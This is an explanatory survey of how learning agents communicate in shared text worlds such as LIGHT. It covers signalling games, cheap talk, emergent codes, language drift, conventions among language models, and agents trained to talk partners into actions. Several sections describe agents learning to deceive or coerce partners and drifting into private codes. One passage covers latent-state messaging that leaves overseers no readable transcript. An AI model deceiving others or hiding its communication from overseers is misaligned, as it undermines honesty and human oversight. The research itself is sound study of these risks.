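# How learning agents communicate, cooperate and persuade one another in shared text-based worlds

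## What is a shared text world, and how do agents learn to talk and act in one?

A text-based world is a simulated environment that exists only as written description. A program keeps track of places, objects and characters, prints what a player would notice, and reads the player's next move as a line of text. In *Zork*, a computer game from 1979, a player who types "climb large tree" learns that there is a bird's nest in the branches. The world is shared when two or more agents can act in it and talk to each other. An agent is whatever chooses the moves, such as a person or a trained model.

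Most early AI research on text games used single-player adventures, where an agent has nobody to talk to. In a shared world, an agent that needs a sword can get another character to hand one over instead of fetching it itself. Researchers study how agents learn to do this, and when the result is cooperation, exploitation or deceit. This work began in a fantasy game and now mostly uses language models.

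### The world of LIGHT

*Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019), by Urbanek, Fan and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, introduced the fantasy game LIGHT, short for Learning in Interactive Games with Humans and Text. Crowdworkers wrote almost all of its 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters, who range from village clerks to trolls. Each character has a persona, a few sentences usually written in the first person. The gravedigger's persona mentions low pay and a wish to talk to someone who isn't dead. Each object has tags that determine how characters can use it, so they can pick up and wield the gravedigger's shovel but can't do anything with the graveyard wall.

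Behind the prose sits a graph, as Prabhumoye, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *I love your chain mail!*. Each location, object and character is a node, and labelled links between nodes record facts such as what contains what. An action adds or removes links. The engine, the program that maintains the graph, also works out which actions are possible at each moment. Some of its rules:

| Action | Condition | Effect |
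|---|---|---|
| get object | actor and object are in the same room; object is portable | actor carries the object |
| give object to agent | both are in the same room; actor has the object | the other agent carries it |
| steal object from agent | both are in the same room; the other agent has it | actor carries it |
| wield object | actor carries the object; it is a weapon | actor wields it |
| hit agent | both are in the same room | the target receives notice of the attack |

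The list of valid actions is usually short. Urbanek and colleagues found that picking at random from it matched the human player's choice 12% of the time, about the rate expected from a list of eight actions. Hitting another character does no damage, which matters later for threats.

One recorded episode, between a servant and a king in a castle foyer, shows how a turn works. The engine gives each player a local view in words: the room, the objects in it, the player's own persona, the partner's name, and what both have said and done so far. The king tells the servant to polish the sceptre and hands it over. The engine checks that the king holds the sceptre, moves its link from the king to the servant, and reports the change. The servant's view and valid actions are updated, so after agreeing to polish the sceptre, the servant can now put it in a small bucket, and does. On each turn, a player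 can say one thing and either take one action or make one of 22 gestures, such as a nod or a frown.

The utterance is free text and does not change the graph. If an agent says "I now own the crown," the crown stays where it was. An utterance can affect the world only if the listener acts differently after hearing it.

Urbanek and colleagues collected 10,777 such episodes between pairs of people, who had characters to play but no assigned goals. ParlAI's *LIGHT* page lists another 41,131 training episodes of dialogue from running the world as a live game.

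### Imitation, reward and the partner

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action or message based on what it has observed. In this research, the policy is usually a neural network.

The simplest way to train an agent is imitation. The network receives situations from human transcripts and adjusts until its output resembles what the human did next. In locations that also appeared in the training data, the best dialogue model of Urbanek and colleagues picked the human's real line out of twenty candidates 76.5% of the time, against 87.5% for people on a smaller sample. For physical actions the best model reached 50.7% and people 62.0%, so even people often failed to predict what another person did. More important for later work, they found that what characters do in LIGHT depends heavily on what has been said. A model that saw past dialogue, actions and gestures predicted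 the next action 40.7% of the time, compared with 18.3% without the dialogue.

Imitation teaches an agent what people tended to do in a situation, which may be a poor guide to getting a particular result. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a number (the reward), and training makes behaviour more likely when reward followed it. Prabhumoye and colleagues gave a speaking agent a reward of 1 if its partner performed a chosen action within a set number of turns, and 0 otherwise. Over many episodes, the kinds of utterance that tended to precede a reward of 1 became more likely, regardless of why they worked. The two methods combine well. These agents started from an imitation model, which gave them passable English, and then trained on reward.

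An agent also needs a partner to train with. Prabhumoye and colleagues used a fixed one, a model that had learned from the human transcripts and did not change while the agent trained. This helped keep the agent's messages in ordinary English, since networks that train together can start using words in ways only they understand, which researchers call language drift. The alternative is self-play, in which an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. The opponent then improves as the agent does, but the agent has to keep adapting to it. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that when two agents learn side by side, each faces an environment that changes because the other is learning.

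### The Markov game

The standard formal model for all this is the partially observable Markov game. It consists of:

- a set of states S (in LIGHT, the graph together with the record of what everyone has said and done);
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ, which here includes utterances;
- an observation function O, which fixes what agent i sees of the state;
- a transition function T, which takes the state and everyone's actions and gives the probability of each next state;
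- for each agent i, a reward function rᵢ, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions.

A policy πᵢ maps agent i's observations to probabilities over the actions in Aᵢ. The agent trains to maximise its expected long-term reward,

Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + … ],

where rᵢ(t) is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its face value. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions. The definition has all agents move at once, but a game with turns fits if the waiting agent's only available action is to wait.

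Because T and rᵢ both depend on other agents' actions, whether a policy is good for one agent depends on the policies of the rest. If the partner's policy is fixed, however, it becomes part of T, and the game reduces to a single-agent problem. Prabhumoye and colleagues framed their task this way. An agent trained like this has learned to handle one particular listener, and it may or may not do well with a listener that is also learning.

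"Partially observable" means that agents see less than the whole state. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) gives the example of poker, where players cannot see each other's cards. In LIGHT, each agent reads its own persona but only its partner's name. Partial observability also gives messages much of their use. If agents saw everything, they could still announce plans or make promises, but they could not tell each other new facts about the world or make each other believe false ones.

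### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

The reward functions determine whether agents have a reason to help each other. In a team game, all agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also allows for mixed settings, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. A listener knows roughly how far to trust a teammate with the same reward, who has no reason to lie, or an opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, who has no reason to be helpful. In a mixed setting, the listener has to work out how far to trust the speaker.

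The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry. In the story, two prisoners each choose between staying silent (cooperating with each other) and confessing (defecting). With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, your own listed first:

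| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent scores one point more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but if all do so, all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

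Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting, greed (wanting the 4) and fear (of getting the 0). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. In a related game, Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets only 3. Fear is then the only motive for defecting, and a promise to cooperate may be enough to remove it if the partner believes it. But in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who believes the promise still does better by defecting, so talk needs to be backed by something else, such as future rounds or a penalty.

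A single action in a text world may not show whether an agent is cooperating. When the king hands over the sceptre and the servant drops it in a bucket, nobody can tell from that action alone whether the king will get it back. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies, and calculate the four payoffs from the long-term rewards that those policies earn against each other.

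### Persuasion, deception and coercion

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways one agent can steer another by how they affect the target's decision. An agent persuades by giving the target information, arguments or framings that lead it to prefer the action the agent wants. It deceives by causing the target to hold false beliefs. It coerces by threatening or imposing penalties, and the target complies to avoid them.

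In one episode from Prabhumoye and colleagues, a guard and an archer stand in an armoury. The guard is the learning agent, and it earns a reward if the archer, a fixed partner, performs the action "get weapon". The guard says, "This is the armory! The king keeps the best weapons here. Take a look". The archer answers that the king might like to see these weapons, and takes one.

If the king does keep his best weapons there, this is persuasion. If the guard had shouted that enemies were climbing the tower when there were none, and the archer had picked up the same weapon because he believed this, the guard would have deceived him. "Pick it up or I will hit you" would be an attempt at coercion. Any of the three lines would have earned the same reward of 1 if it worked, whether or not what the guard said was true.

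The definitions are also hard to apply to this archer. It loses nothing when it is hit in LIGHT, and it has no reward to lose, because it learned only by imitation. If it gave in to a threat, the likely reason would be that people in the transcripts tended to do so. It is also unclear whether the archer can be persuaded, since it may not prefer anything. Smith and colleagues argue that current language-model agents do have something to lose, because they have tasks to complete and tools they depend on, and another agent can put those at risk.

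Intention is harder to identify. Smith and colleagues define influence as deliberate steering, and the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* defines deception as deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. But it is unclear what "deliberate" means for a small network that produces certain lines because similar ones earned reward. A definition based on effect is easier to apply, but it also counts honest mistakes. Both approaches require someone to establish what was false, which is easier in simulated settings. Smith and colleagues count a claim about the world as false if the scenario's documents contradict it, and in LIGHT the graph could be used to check claims about who holds what.

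Real attempts also mix the categories. A guard who falsely warns that the captain flogs unarmed archers is both threatening and lying.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Researchers call something "emergent" when it arises in training without anyone having specified it. In work on communication, one example is an invented code, in which agents that train together begin to use symbols, or English words, with meanings no human gave them. Prabhumoye and colleagues kept the partner fixed to avoid this, as did Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) in *How to Motivate Your Dragon*, which gave LIGHT characters quests to pursue.

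The other case is an unscripted strategy in ordinary language, such as the guard's remark. The agent chose its sentences from about 111,000 lines that people had written, so it had little room to invent a vocabulary. But no programmer had told it that praising the king's weapons would get an archer to pick one up. Leibo and colleagues describe a similar case without language, in which agents rewarded only for collecting apples learned to knock their rivals out of the game when apples were scarce.

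A fixed partner and a stock of human-written sentences guard against invented codes but not against unscripted strategies. These strategies are harder to spot in a transcript because every line reads like normal conversation.

### Why researchers chose text

Researchers use text worlds in large part because they are easier to build and learn in than 3D ones. Jansen (2021), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments*, notes that a new object in a text world needs no 3D model and that the agent need not learn to recognise it from pixels. Text worlds typically offer dozens of verbs and thousands of valid verb-and-object combinations, while 3D simulators tend to have one or a few commands for handling objects. Text worlds also record speech and action in one transcript that a person can read from start to finish. Their use now extends beyond fantasy games.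 *TextArena* (2025), a collection of text games for training and testing language models on skills that include negotiation and deception, began with more than 57 environments, and *AutoHarness* (2026) lists 145.

Text worlds leave out much of the real world's detail. Jansen describes the physics of text simulators as low-fidelity and their transfer to real environments as limited, although agents that first practised on a text version of a household task did learn the 3D version faster. Text worlds also leave out perception. An agent that reads the word "apple" cannot mistake it for a pear, and it learns of a speaker's tone of voice only if someone writes it down. LIGHT's recorded episodes are even more limited because each one stays in a single location, so the archer could not have gone to the top of the tower to see whether anyone was climbing it.

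## How do messages between learning agents come to mean something?

The guard in LIGHT could rely on English, which the archer already understood. Agents that start without a shared language have to settle on meanings through use. The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest version of this problem in 1969, and researchers now call it the signalling game.

### A game with two flags

Enemies are equally likely to come to the north gate or the south gate, and a watchman on a tower can see which. He can raise a red flag or a blue one, but nobody has told him or the archer below what the flags mean. The archer sees only the flag and runs to one of the gates. Both get a reward of 1 if the archer runs to the correct gate and 0 otherwise.

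Red can mean north and blue south, or the other way round. Both conventions work perfectly, and both players always get 1. But the watchman might also raise red whatever he sees, while the archer ignores the flag. The archer is then right half the time, and both average 0.5. Neither can improve on this alone, because the archer would ignore an informative flag and can learn nothing from one that is always red. An outcome that no player can improve on alone is called a Nash equilibrium.

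Let p be the chance that the watchman raises red when the attack comes from the north, and q the chance that he raises red when it comes from the south. Let r be the chance that the archer runs north on seeing red, and s the chance that he runs north on seeing blue. Each player's expected payoff is then

½ + ½ (p − q)(r − s).

The first bracket is how much the flag depends on the attack, and the second is how much the archer's choice depends on the flag. If either is zero, the payoff is 0.5 whatever the other is.

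A simple form of reinforcement learning can find a convention. Each player starts with a weight of 1 on every option, chooses in proportion to the weights, and adds 1 to the weight of any choice that earns a reward. Suppose the enemies come from the north, and the watchman happens to raise red and the archer to run north. The probability that the watchman raises red for north (p) and the probability that the archer runs north on red (r) then both rise from ½ to ⅔, and the expected payoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.514. Because the archer is now more likely to run north on red, the watchman earns more by raising red for north and blue for south, which in turn gives the archer more reason to follow the flags. If the watchman had happened to raise blue in the first round, the same process would have pushed towards the opposite convention.

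When the two attacks are equally likely, accidents like this easily upset the uninformative outcome, though it can still last if both players stop trying alternatives too early. The uninformative outcome is also more attractive when one state is more common than the other. If nine attacks in ten come from the north, an archer who always runs north earns 0.9 on average without looking at the flag.

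### When the sender wants something else

Now suppose the watchman's house stands by the north gate, so he gets 1 whenever the archer runs north. The archer's reward is unchanged. If they start with the honest convention, the archer earns 1 and the watchman averages 0.5. The watchman can get 1 every time by always raising red, but this lowers the archer's average to 0.5.

At first this is deception, and it works because the archer still believes the flag. An archer who keeps learning will find that red is right only half the time and will have no reason to follow it. As long as one flag makes the archer more likely to run north, the watchman does best by always raising that flag, which then carries no information. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which the flag is informative. But an archer with a fixed policy would keep running north on red. So an agent that learns to mislead a fixed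 partner may have learned a trick that would soon stop working on a partner that learns.

Economists call messages like these flags cheap talk. Sending them does not in itself lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything, and the receiver can't check them. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender's and receiver's interests differ. In their best-known example, the sender knows a number x, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the sender is a scout reporting to his captain, and x is the share of the garrison needed to meet an attack. The captain wants to send exactly x of the garrison, while the scout wants him to send x + b. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the share he wants sent and the share the captain sends.

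A vague language can last where exact reports can't, because a scout whose captain believed his exact reports would add b to the true number. With b = 0.1, the scout says "small" when x is below 0.3 and "large" when it is above, and the captain sends the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A scout who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses, so he gains nothing by switching words. A difference of interests this large can support at most two words. The cut-off between them is ½ − 2b, which falls to zero when b reaches ¼, and from that point on no message conveys anything.

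Messages become vaguer as the players' interests diverge, and once those interests differ enough, messages carry no information. This result assumes a single round and players who reason perfectly. Over repeated rounds, a listener can punish a liar, which may keep messages honest for longer.

### Networks that invent a code

Many neural agents of the 2010s sent each other lists of numbers, which worked but were hard for people to read. Partly for this reason, researchers turned to games with discrete symbols. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), two networks play a referential game, a version of Lewis's game with photographs. Both networks see two pictures, such as a cat and a car, but only the sender knows which is the target. It sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver picks a picture. Both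 get a reward of 1 if the choice is right.

The pictures covered 463 kinds of object, and after training the pairs succeeded in 99% to 100% of games. A sender designed to compare the two pictures feature by feature used up to 58 symbols, but a more generic sender succeeded with only two, which roughly separated living from non-living things. That distinction doesn't separate a cow from a dog, so the agents probably also relied on visual details that people would not put into words.

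Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether the symbols matched human concepts. They grouped objects by the symbol the sender used most for them, then measured the share of objects that belonged to the most common category in their group, such as mammals or weapons. The best score was 46%, which was 27 percentage points above chance. They then showed the two networks different photographs of the same kinds of object, so the sender might get a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. This was meant to make the symbols refer to concepts instead of pixels. The scores rose by a few points, but the margin over chance shrank in three of the four comparable set-ups, so there is only weak evidence that the change brought the symbols closer to human concepts.

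Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, let the sender use sequences of symbols, which are more like sentences. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning, where the sender learns only whether the game went well, with a method that passes the training signal back through an approximation of the message to indicate how each symbol should change. Agents trained with the second method learned much faster and developed more effective codes.

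In all these games, both networks were rewarded for the same outcome. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when their rewards differ. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each has its own hidden value for each kind of item. They take turns proposing a split until one accepts the other's latest offer. If time runs out, both get nothing. In different versions of the game, agents could exchange proposals, strings of arbitrary symbols, both or neither. The symbols did not commit the sender to anything. When agents could exchange only symbols, they still made proposals, but the other agent could not see them.

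Some pairs were selfish, with each agent rewarded for its own share. Others were prosocial, and both agents received the sum of the two shares. The table gives the joint reward as a fraction of the maximum.

| Agents | No communication | Symbols only |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Selfish agents gained nothing from the symbols and mostly repeated a single one. They learned to compromise when they could see each other's proposals, which were binding once accepted. Prosocial agents used the symbols to share information. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the agents' hidden values from their messages. It was right 81% of the time for the agent that moved second, but only 26% for the agent that moved first, compared with 20% by chance. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, although the rules did not assign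 those roles.

The benefit of communicating was modest, since prosocial agents got 95% of the possible reward without it. Selfish agents can sometimes learn to communicate too. In a slightly modified version of the negotiation game, competing agents did so, but only when both benefited. That fits the theory, in which partly shared interests can support some communication.

### Does the message change anything?

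In the photograph game, success is proof of communication, because the receiver has no other way to know the target. Communication is harder to detect in a world where agents can also act. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions, both of which communication requires. *Positive signalling* means that a message depends on what the sender has observed or is about to do. *Positive listening* means that the message changes what the receiver does. In the flag game, positive signalling corresponds to p − q and positive listening to r − s.

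Lowe and colleagues showed that the first can occur without the second. Two agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged symbols, and then each chose an action. The payoffs changed at random every round. One agent's symbols came to predict its own next action, which looked like an announcement of its plans. The usual measure of this is speaker consistency,

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ],

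where the sum runs over all pairs of an action a and a message m by the same agent. It is zero if the messages say nothing about the actions. In games with two actions it came to 0.202.

The researchers then replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The sender's choice of message could no longer affect its partner, yet speaker consistency was still 0.198. The correlation arose because a single network produced both the action and the message, so information about the agent's next action also influenced its symbols. When separate networks produced the two, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

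Lowe and colleagues proposed a direct measure of listening, the *causal influence of communication*. The experimenter keeps the situation the same, swaps in each possible message, and records how much the receiver's action probabilities change. The swap made almost no difference in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. The agents could already see each other's payoffs, so the messages gave them little new information.

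Simpler tests can mislead. Counting how often a given message goes with a given action by the receiver across many games misses a receiver that reads the message correctly but responds differently depending on the payoffs, because the differences average out. Cutting the channel after training may hurt performance just because the missing input is unfamiliar to the network. A higher reward when agents train with a channel than without one is better evidence that they use it, but it doesn't show which messages matter. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also notes that communication may play only a supporting role in complex environments.

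The same caution applies to agents that speak English. The guard and the archer could have a sensible conversation even if the guard's words did not lead the archer to pick up a weapon. Replaying the scene with a different line from the guard would show whether the archer still picks up the weapon.

### Language drift

Agents that start with a human language may not keep using it. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured how far two networks moved away from English. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both learned from human translations before training together with the sole goal of getting the German right.

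The messages in this game were in English, and every sentence had a human translation, so the researchers could check the messages at each stage. They used BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one.

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Sender fixed, receiver trains | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both train, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
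| Both train, reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both train, reward for fluency and for matching a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without a constraint, the German improved while the English deteriorated. In one message the sender wrote "table" six times in a row, yet the receiver's German was largely correct. In another version of the pair, the sender came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the human translation had "child", and the receiver translated "punk" as "Kind", German for child. No training text had linked the two words.

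This happened because the reward depended only on the German. If the sender starts using an odd word consistently, a receiver that is also learning can adapt to it without any loss of reward. The reward also does little to preserve grammar that the receiver can do without. Compared with the constrained versions, the unconstrained sender lost grammatical words such as "to" far more than nouns. The process is the same as in the flag game, except that the agents replace an existing convention instead of building one from nothing.

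Good performance did not require drift here. About three quarters of the improvement in German appeared even when the sender was fixed and could not drift. The constrained pairs also did better on the task than the unconstrained pair, perhaps because the constraints kept the networks from developing poor codes.

A private code also ties agents to the partners they trained with. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to negotiate with several prosocial partners, and different pairs used the symbols in almost unrelated ways. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, a survey by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports more generally that agents trained separately often can't understand each other. Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents to describe what they saw in human-defined language. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language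 Model Augmentation* (2026), this helped them work with new partners better than an emergent code did.

### Ways to keep the language

One remedy is to stop training one of the agents, as the early LIGHT experiments did. A listener that learned from people and is then held fixed will not start taking "punk" to mean "child", so a speaker gains nothing by using the word that way. But the speaker may still find strange phrases that happen to trigger the response it is trained to get.

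Another is to limit the agent to lines that people wrote, as in the guard's case. Every message is then good English, but its meaning can still change. Two agents that train together could come to use "Lovely weather today" as an order to attack.

The third remedy is to penalize messages that depart from the original model's language. Lee and colleagues added a reward for messages that were likely under a separate language model trained on ordinary English text. This restored much of the English, but it also favoured common words and punctuation, and one version scattered quotation marks through its messages. Fluent messages can still have the wrong meaning. In Lee and colleagues' example, a sender that has to convey two elephants and a lion writes that democracy is a political system, and a receiver could learn to decode this.

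They therefore added a reward for messages that matched a photograph of the scene. With both rewards, and a language model trained on picture captions, the English score reached 26.24, close to the original 27.18. They found no cases like "punk" in this version. The method needs an independent record of what the message is about, such as a picture or, in LIGHT, perhaps the graph.

A more common form of penalty compares the agent with a frozen copy of itself from before the training. If π is the current policy, π₀ the frozen copy, m the message and o what the agent has observed, the reward R becomes

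R − β log [ π(m | o) / π₀(m | o) ].

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a message that is now 100 times as likely as it was under the frozen copy of the original model receives a penalty of about 0.46. Because the frozen copy is given the same situation, it would assign a low probability to a remark about democracy in a scene with elephants. The penalty therefore discourages some changes of meaning as well as bad grammar. If β is too high, the agent can't learn much new behavior. If the task reward is large enough, drift can still increase the agent's total reward despite the penalty.

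### Conventions among language models

Agents built on large language models already share a human language, but they can still form new conventions within it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 such agents played a naming game. In each interaction, two agents drawn at random each chose one of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five interactions in its prompt but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

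The agents' networks did not change during the game, so the agents learned only through this short memory. Even so, every group came to agree on a single letter. Three of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached agreement within about 15 rounds of play across the group, and Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others, although interchangeable letters should win equally often. This was partly because individual agents had preferences. When "A" was available, for example, most agents chose it from the start. But groups also developed a preference when their members had none to begin with. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is close to even, and 56.3% of the time in their third.

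The bias came from how the agents reacted to failure. An agent that failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this build up, because an agent that meets M more often also succeeds with it more often. Testing a single agent with no history would have shown no preference.

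Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group. Among the models, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group had started with. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on their weaker letter switched without any added agents.

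This is good evidence that groups of language models can form conventions nobody chose, and that a few stubborn members can sometimes replace those conventions. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because the letters did not refer to anything. The agents only had to match, as when drivers settle on one side of the road. In Lewis's game, a signal also has to carry information about something the receiver can't see. The agents were also told to maximise their points, which they earned by matching. Agents with a real task and partly conflicting interests may behave differently.

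Some designers avoid the question by specifying the messages themselves. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program that turns each agent's observations into messages for its teammates. In one StarCraft task, only one unit can see the enemy, and its teammates need to know where the enemy is. People can read the program to see what each message means.

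Other researchers are moving away from readable messages. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys systems in which language models pass each other their internal numerical states instead of words, which can save time and improve accuracy. Eight of the twelve representative methods it compares need no extra training, but it rates most of them only fair at connecting different kinds of model. With these methods, an overseer would have no English transcript to read, even if neither model had drifted.

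## How can an agent learn to talk a partner into an action?

In 2020 Prabhumoye and colleagues limited a learning agent in LIGHT to talking. It could not pick things up, hand them over or even nod, and it earned a reward only when another character took a particular action.

### A task for talk alone

Each episode starts from a scene that two people played. The learner takes one character and its partner takes the other. The learner's goal is to get the partner to do something its character did in the human game. This can be a game action, such as "get weapon", or an emote, LIGHT's name for gestures like smiling and sighing. The learner sees the goal, the setting, its own persona and everything said and done so far. The learner then speaks, and the partner answers and may act. The learner earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average reward is the share of episodes in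 which it succeeded. The researchers ran the task with one turn and with three turns.

The fixed partner never sees the goal, and it neither gains nor loses by performing it.

All the agents are retrieval models, which choose an existing sentence instead of composing one. One network turns the situation into a vector (a list of numbers), another does the same for each line that players wrote, and the agent says the line whose vector best matches the situation's. The partner picks its actions the same way, from those the game engine allows at that moment. These are small models from 2020, and their scores are weak evidence of what a current language model could do in the same game.

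### Three ways to choose a line

The first agent learned only by imitation. Prabhumoye and colleagues found every point in the human games where a character took an action. They treated that action as if it had been the other player's goal, and trained a network to pick the line that the other player had just said. This *inverse model* works backwards from an action to the words before it.

This method is weak because the players had no assigned goals. If a squire said "good morning" just before a knight put on his helmet, the inverse model learns "good morning" as a way to get a knight to put on his helmet. Players could also act, so a partner may have been responding to a gift rather than to the words.

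The other two agents start from the inverse model and then learn from reward. The *topic* agent learns what to talk about:

1. The inverse model turns every situation in the training games into a vector.
2. A standard algorithm sorts these vectors into groups, 200 in the main experiments. People tended to say similar things in the situations within a group, so each group serves as a topic. In a version with 50 groups, one consisted of animal noises, another of questions about prices, and another of requests for a favour.
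3. A second network learns from the human games to pick a line that suits both the situation and a given topic.
4. The researchers freeze both networks. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only a small third network, which picks the topic in light of the situation and the goal.

This agent can learn, for example, that affection is a good topic when the goal is a hug. The frozen network then generates the wording.

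The *top-K* agent chooses among whole sentences. The inverse model proposes the K lines it rates most likely, again 200 in the main experiments, and the agent learns which of them to say. In the simpler of two versions, s is the vector for the situation and vᵢ the vector for line i. Each line gets a score, and the scores become probabilities:

tᵢ = (As + b) · vᵢ,  π(i) = exp(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ).

Training changes only the matrix A and the vector b. The main results come from the other version, which replaces this formula with a small network that processes all the candidates together.

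Neither agent can give a word a new meaning, because reward changes only which line the agent picks. The lines stay as people wrote them, and the partner still reacts to each one the same way.

### What the agents achieved

The table gives the share of goals reached within three turns. Familiar settings are locations that also appeared in the training games.

| Agent | Game actions, familiar | Game actions, new | Emotes, familiar | Emotes, new |
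|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random remark | 0.349 | 0.344 | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| Inverse model | 0.414 | 0.410 | 0.262 | 0.266 |
| Top-K | 0.537 | 0.449 | 0.400 | 0.349 |
| Topic | 0.561 | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.427 |

Both reward-trained agents beat imitation in every comparison. With 1,000 test episodes, the small difference between their scores on game actions in familiar settings could be due to chance. Both also partly memorized their training scenes. The topic agent scored 0.752 on those, well above its score on new episodes.

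A topic agent played the guard who praised the king's weapons until the archer took one. In another success, it played a townsperson whose goal was to get a villager to take off a cloak. The townsperson said it was cold and offered the villager a coat. The villager accepted gratefully, mentioned a wet shoe, and took off the cloak. In a third, the agent played a songbird whose goal was to get a wasp to hit it. The songbird told the wasp to get lost, and the wasp answered that it controlled this land and hit the songbird.

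Success depended heavily on the verb. Over three turns, the topic agent got its partner to hug 85% of the time and to hit 64% of the time, but to drop something only 7% of the time and to put an object somewhere only 4% of the time. Hugging and hitting made up 39% of the goals but more than half of the successes.

The agent's favourite lines suggest why. It preferred declarations of love for hugs and insults such as "Be gone you foul beast!" for blows. Its ten favourite lines for each of getting, putting, giving, dropping, stealing and wearing included "Here sir, I found this," which draws attention to an object but doesn't indicate what to do with it. The agent could ask the partner to put the coin on the table only if a player had once written such a line.

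### How much the talking added

A random remark already succeeds about a third of the time because the goals came from what the partner's character had done in the same scene, so they were things such a character was likely to do anyway. A version of the inverse model that was not given the goal, and so made small talk that fitted the scene, did no better than random (0.345).

The topic agent succeeds in 0.561 of episodes and random remarks succeed in 0.349, so the agent gains 0.212, or about one episode in five, by choosing its words. That is roughly a third of the episodes in which random remarks fail. In new settings the gain falls to 0.152. For emotes, which random remarks seldom bring about, the gain is 0.282 in familiar settings and 0.242 in new ones.

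Most of the trained topic agent's advantage over random remarks comes from its choice of topic. When the researchers made the agent raise topics at random, its one-turn score on game actions dropped from 0.359 to 0.217, not far above the 0.183 for random remarks.

The exact size of the gain is less certain. With 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 topics instead of 200, the three-turn score ranged from 0.477 to 0.523, which would make the gain 0.13 to 0.17. The gain is also measured against a learner that talks at random, and a silent learner might have scored higher or lower than that.

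### Three turns, but little planning

Some goals take preparation. A character can't put a coin on a table until it is holding the coin, so a speaker may have to get the partner to pick it up first. An agent that plans should do well on such goals when it has three turns.

Prabhumoye and colleagues divided the goals into two groups: those where at least one topic or line available to the agent would have produced the action in a single turn, and those where none would. Given three turns, the topic agent achieved 68.6% of the goals in the first group and 6.8% in the second. The best agent on the second group achieved 7.8%. The reported averages imply that about a fifth of all goals were in the second group.

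A comparison with an agent trained on single turns supports the same conclusion. When allowed to speak three times, the one-turn topic agent reached 4.4% of the hard goals, or about nine goals, while the agent trained on three turns reached fourteen. On the easy goals, the one-turn agent scored 61.6% and the three-turn agent 68.6%. Training over three turns thus helped mostly with goals that one good remark could already achieve. Part of the benefit may have come from variety, because the three-turn agent repeated a line in 26% of episodes and the one-turn agent in 37%.

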